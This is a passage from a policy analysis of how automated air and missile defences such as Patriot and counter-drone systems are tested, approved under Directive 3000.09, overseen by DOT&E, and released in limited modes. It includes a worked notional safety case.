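The Iranian attack on Al Udeid Air Base in June 2025 shows why scoring rules matter even for a single missile. President Trump said at first that the defenders had let one missile pass because it posed no threat. The Pentagon later confirmed that a missile had hit the base. If the rule is that defenders must stop every missile, analysts who exclude harmless ones could count the raid as defeated on Trump's account, but would have to count it as a failure on the Pentagon's. DOT&E's judgement that Patriot showed "some capability" is consistent with both accounts and doesn't include a success rate.

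The attack on Al Udeid was also an easier test than a surprise attack would be, because Iran gave notice beforehand. Statistically, it counts as only one raid.

Some combat data must be kept from the public because they could expose unrepaired weaknesses. But DOT&E already writes classified reports, so that need can't by itself justify its lack of access to the Army's data on Patriot in Ukraine. Restrictions on information that belongs to Ukraine may explain the gap, but DOT&E gives no reason for it.

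This gap is especially important because missile-defence tests still lack an accredited Patriot model, and combat recordings could supply real-world data for validating one. The Army can use the recordings for its own analysis, but an independent office can't check whether the Army chose representative engagements, counted undetected missiles or treated doubtful kills as successes.

Redactions also make it hard for outsiders to learn from investigations. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026) describes the Port Shuaiba report as nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. The Navy removed many of the conclusions from its *Gettysburg* investigation. Readers can still learn which systems failed, but they can't always tell how much weight investigators gave each cause.

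Even a change of terms can make the record harder to use. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the Pentagon has replaced "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for attacks on US or allied forces. An analyst who searches only for the old term will see an apparent drop in incidents after December 2026. The new term also fits some cases badly. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the crew had not meant to launch at all, so calling the error "incorrect targeting" would hide the mode confusion that a test most needed to find.

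## Deciding whether a system may be used, and in which mode

An official who decides whether a defence may be used receives evidence from live raids, simulations, failure searches, crew trials and perhaps combat recordings, all covering different conditions. Engineers can organise this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to its evidence and lists the assumptions and gaps. The official can then see which evidence supports permitting each mode, and may allow one while refusing another.

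### A notional safety case

Suppose an air base expects raids of up to six propeller-driven attack drones, and occasionally cruise missiles. Its defence can wait for a person to approve each engagement or engage automatically while a supervisor watches. The crew arms the weapons only when distant radars report a possible raid, so the weapons are armed for about 50 hours in 90 days. About eight civilian and friendly aircraft an hour fly within range unless controllers close the airspace. The official wants the chance of a wrongful engagement over the 90 days to be below 1%.

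| Claim | Evidence | Assumption or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode stops at least 90% of drone raids | 46 live raids, one failure | No raids in heavy rain |
| The software rarely selects a harmless aircraft | 30,000 recorded passes, none selected; 300 of the aircraft had no transponder signal or flew a strange route | Recorded aircraft can't react to warnings |
| Closed airspace is nearly empty | One stray aircraft per 100 hours in past closures | Those closures were in peacetime |
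| Crews catch most wrong recommendations | 54 of 60 inserted errors caught | Six tracks at most |
| The stop command works | 300 stops with dummy weapons, no failures | The same type of launcher each time |

By the rule of three, the 30,000 passes support an upper limit of one wrong selection in 10,000 passes. About 400 aircraft will fly past an open base while the weapons are armed, so the chance of a wrongful engagement in automatic mode could be as high as 4%, which is too high. If the crew has to approve each engagement and catches at least 80% of the errors (the lower end of the range that the crew trial supports), the upper limit falls to 0.8%. This is only a rough limit because it comes from multiplying two cautious limits, but it is under 1%.

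In closed airspace, the crew should expect an average of 0.5 stray aircraft in 50 hours. A pilot who strays into a closed zone is probably lost or has a broken radio, so the relevant evidence is the 300 unusual passes, which support a limit no lower than 1%. Multiplying 0.5 by 1% gives a risk of 0.5%, which is still acceptable. Using the one in 10,000 figure instead would give 0.005%, understating the risk by a factor of 100.

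The evidence therefore supports automatic engagement of drones in closed airspace. In open airspace, the crew must approve each engagement. The crew must approve every engagement of a cruise missile in either airspace, because the base has tested the system against cruise missiles only in a simulation that officials accredited for two missiles.

The official shouldn't treat approval as a safe default without testing it, because requiring approval can make the defence less effective. The safety case should also state this drawback. Suppose crews approved every engagement in another 61 live drone raids, and six raids got through. That would support a success rate of only about 81% at 95% confidence, short of the 90% shown for automatic mode. Approval is still practical against drones because they are slow. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover ten kilometres, and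 six careful reviews take about 60 seconds. A cruise missile at 250 metres per second covers the same distance in 40 seconds, so requiring approval may leave the base poorly defended against missiles.

A reviewer should then look for ways the argument could fail. The rate of one stray per 100 hours comes from peacetime closures, whereas on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly jets had landed when some were still in the air. If four jets with faulty transponders return to the notional base during a closure, the risk rises from 0.5% to about 4.5%. The release should therefore forbid automatic mode whenever a friendly aircraft is due. The permission should also lapse unless controllers keep renewing the closure. Otherwise, if nobody tells the crew that the airspace has reopened, the defence will still be in automatic mode when the first airliner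 arrives.

People can also complete a safety case as a paperwork exercise and miss real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. It helps to assign someone outside the programme to look for reasons why each claim might be false.

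### Who decides under Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Both times, the three include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

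Most of the defences described so far don't need this review. The directive exempts systems that select and engage "materiel targets" under an operator's supervision, if they provide local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks on a crewed vehicle or ship, or on an installation with people in it. The notional base's defences qualify, so its military service would decide through the ordinary acquisition process. Pentagon guidance must require officials to document why a system is exempt. An exempt system still needs rigorous testing, clear controls for switching functions on and off, and a way to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it can't keep within the intended time and area.

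There are good reasons for the exemption. Automated guns and missiles have defended ships for decades, their targets are mostly objects, and a crew under attack has little time. But Patriot is also this kind of defence, and it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. "Materiel" clearly covers a drone or a missile, but it is less clear whether it covers a crewed fighter. An official who wants to rely on the exemption to engage crewed aircraft should get a legal answer before the defence is in use.

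The exemption also affects what happens after an update. A system that went through senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. An exempt defence has no such approval. Instead, its service, the under secretary for research and DOT&E must arrange monitoring to spot changes that call for more testing. This could work as well as a new review, but only if those offices have enough people to do the monitoring.

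The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, the Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver and give an unclassified account of the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must also report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. They add that the Pentagon doesn't have to update Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a Pentagon official wouldn't say at a briefing whether any weapon had been through it.

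The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would write the review into law and require supervision by operators, a way to stop the system, and records of how it selected its targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. Neither version is law, and the final text may differ from both.

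Part of the argument over the rewrite comes from loose wording. A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If "in the loop" means that a person approves each engagement, this is wrong, because the exemption for local defence covers systems that select and engage targets by themselves under human supervision. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive as requiring broader human involvement in how, when and where people use a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

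### Testing law and legal review

US law has long barred a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it completes initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must tell the defence secretary and Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees can't run the test. These rules restrict full production but not use, so a service may send early units to a base under attack. If it does, the director must report what testing has shown so far.

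The Pentagon also issued a manual in December 2024 on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual could change soon, because the White House memorandum told the Pentagon to bring its related policies into line and gave the National Security Agency and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. If those methods mainly suit office software or intelligence analysis, testers of raid defences will still need their own rules for live targets, crews and weapons.

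Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon's use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". A lawyer reviewing the notional defence might find nothing unlawful in automatic engagement of drones in closed airspace, yet object to the same setting beside a busy airport. The lawyer needs the safety case to make that distinction, because a specification sheet won't contain the 4% figure. An approved weapon can still be used illegally, so commanders also have to take precautions in each attack.

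The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires a legal review of new weapons. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates that review when a system goes through the senior approval process. With software, it is hard to decide when a weapon becomes new. An update that lets an existing gun choose its own targets changes the legal assessment far more than a new barrel would.

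Britain has ratified the protocol, so the review is a treaty duty there. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as flexible as the American one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three such phrases among Australia's coalition partners. In practice, Britain differs more from America in its long use of safety cases and in giving named "duty holders" personal responsibility for risks to life. American officials must also formally accept remaining safety risks, but they rely less on a single written argument. The British arrangement would make it easier to find out who had allowed automatic mode at the notional base and why, although the Nimrod case shows that it doesn't guarantee a good argument.

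Good rules also don't guarantee compliance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

### The dispute over independent testing

DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programmes and for any others on its oversight list. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure for the staff than GAO's published table does, because the two count different things:

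| What the figure counts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts in GAO's table, added up across the office's divisions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| All civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense | 126 | 30 | Not given |
| Civilian posts with someone in them, according to Breaking Defense | 106 | Not given | Not given |

GAO's table doesn't account for the other 37 posts. Its staff figures include administrators but leave out military personnel, so none of these totals gives the number of people who assess weapons. By January 2026 the office had half as many authorised posts as in GAO's May 2025 figure. The divisions recovered unevenly. The space and strategic division fell from 14 posts to three, then rose to nine, while the land division fell from 19 to four, then rose only to five.

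The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts can't explain all of this, since some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload for the remaining staff still went up. In GAO's table, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly six when staffing was lowest, and was still almost four in January 2026.

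Hegseth argued that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. That is about $3 million for each of the 96 posts in the larger count, so most of the saving would have to come from something other than salaries, such as contracts. The general argument is reasonable, because an independent office can duplicate a service's own testing, and delaying a weapon delays the protection it provides.

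GAO accepted in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that they had also reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know well, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise, which matters when testing a defence that has to work through jamming. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure rooms it needs for classified work.

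These officers are defending their own jobs, and they warn of a higher risk of missed faults without documenting a failure in the field. But the Pentagon restored 15 posts within about seven months, which suggests the first cut went too deep. The critics have the stronger argument about capacity. The test office was still analysing its own staffing and workload in June 2026. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, while the same Senate bill would give it more work.

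Programmes can also avoid some of this scrutiny by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding equipment. The officers worry that services could use it to get around some operational and live-fire tests. GAO found that more of the largest programmes were using the route in 2026. In its letter on the reorganisation, GAO therefore asks whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes.

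### What is known about oversight of Golden Dome

That question matters for Golden Dome, which combines many programmes, some of them secret. DOT&E already reports on the missile defences that Golden Dome will build on. However, GAO's summary of the reorganisation doesn't mention Golden Dome, and there appears to be no public list of which new parts the test office oversees. The public evidence that the exercises so far went well is mainly statements by the programme's own leaders. Independent testers may be testing classified parts, but there is no public confirmation of this.

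Directive 3000.09 also fits the programme badly. A shield over a whole country is hard to describe as "local defense", so an automatic mode for interceptors in space would probably need the senior review or a waiver. But officials first have to decide what counts as the weapon. A satellite might detect a missile, software from another programme might choose the interceptor, and a launcher from a third might fire it. Together the three select and engage a target, though none does so alone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain as one weapon system. For a safety case this is clearly right, because a duplicate track or a late message can make the defence unsafe even if each component is sound on its own.

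Operators can choose the shield's level of automation, so approving the shield as a whole wouldn't show which levels the evidence supports.

### Using a defence before the evidence is complete

When an attack is likely, longer testing puts people at risk. The drone that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba arrived undetected, and corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after 28 soldiers died there. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that since November 2026 Pentagon officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". This makes the harm from waiting visible, but if officials record only that harm, refusing a request will always look worse than granting it, even near an airport. The same form should have a line for the risk to friendly and civilian aircraft.

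The notional base can put numbers on both. Suppose it expects four drone raids in the next 90 days, with the airspace open, and its old guns stop half of them:

| Choice for the next 90 days | Raids expected to get through | Ceiling on the chance of a wrongful engagement by the new defence |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for more tests | 2 | None |
| Use the new defence, with approval | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Use the new defence in automatic mode | 0.1 | 4% |

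Waiting is the worst choice unless the official is very unsure of the test results. Approval mode provides most of the benefit. Automatic mode would stop another 0.3 raids on average but would add up to 3.2 percentage points to the risk. If the aircraft at risk carried 150 people, the maximum added risk would mean 4.8 expected deaths, and automatic mode would then save lives overall only if each successful raid killed more than about 16 people. The 4% is an upper bound, though, and the true figure may be far lower. If testers ran another 270,000 recorded passes through the software without an error, the upper bound would fall to 0.4%, below the official's limit. They could do this while the crew used approval mode.

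An operating limit can often protect people until a fix arrives, so the choice is rarely between using a defence and not using it at all. At Dhahran, regular restarts would have kept the timing error small while engineers finished the new software. More testing doesn't always delay a system's use either. GAO found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly during development.

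Temporary permission to use a defence before testing is complete can become permanent by default, because once a base depends on the defence, taking it away to finish the tests feels reckless. The official should agree on the remaining tests, their dates and who will pay for them before the first unit is sent out.

### Limited release, and how to end it

A limited release would allow one software version, only at the notional base, to engage drones automatically in raids of up to six when the airspace is closed, no friendly aircraft are due and there is no heavy rain. The release would expire after 90 days. The defence should then require human approval for each engagement instead of shutting down, or the official will feel forced to renew the release whatever the evidence shows. Renewal should require new results, since a signature alone would only extend the old assumptions.

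The safety case also supplies the conditions for retesting, because each number in it can go out of date:

| Event | What it does to the argument | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic doubles | The ceiling for approval mode rises from 0.8% to 1.6% | Arm the weapons for fewer hours until more recordings lower it |
| Strays in closed airspace rise to one in 40 hours | The ceiling for automatic mode rises from 0.5% to 1.25% | Suspend automatic mode |
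| An update changes the tracker or the identification rules | The raids and passes describe the old version | Keep the old version in use until the new one has its own results |
| The enemy starts using a drone that resembles a light aircraft | The identification results no longer cover the threat | Require approval, and test with both kinds of aircraft |
| The software selects one harmless aircraft | At most a 4% chance in 90 days of open airspace if the claim was right | Suspend automatic mode and investigate |
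| Two of the first four raids get through | About a 5% chance if the defence stops 90% of raids | Review the raid claim at once |

A single raid getting through is not on the list of reasons to suspend a defence. A defence that stops 90% of raids has a 34% chance of letting through at least one of four raids, so a single failure is often bad luck. The official should still read the report, because the cause may be a fault that will recur.

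These reports have to include near misses, such as when the software selects a light aircraft and the operator refuses to fire. The system should log these cases automatically, since a crew at the end of a raid may forget or fear blame, and the logs should go to someone outside the programme as well as to the developer. Other bases with the same software need the warning too. The Senate committee's bill would create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be most useful if it also recorded how many aircraft flew past safely.

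Someone needs clear authority to withdraw a mode without calling a meeting. It makes sense to let the base commander or the officer on watch switch from automatic mode to approval mode immediately, and to let only the official who granted the release allow automatic mode again. If leaving automatic mode is as hard as returning to it, people will hesitate when they see the first odd engagement. There should also be a way to withdraw the mode everywhere at once, in case the fault is in shared software. Testers can try this during a simulated raid with one unit's data link down, then check which mode that unit is in when the link returns.

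The company that wrote the software may be the first to discover a fault. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents the company from switching off a defence during an attack, but also from withdrawing a dangerous mode on its own. The contract should therefore require the company to report faults within hours, and should name an officer who can act on the report at any time of day.
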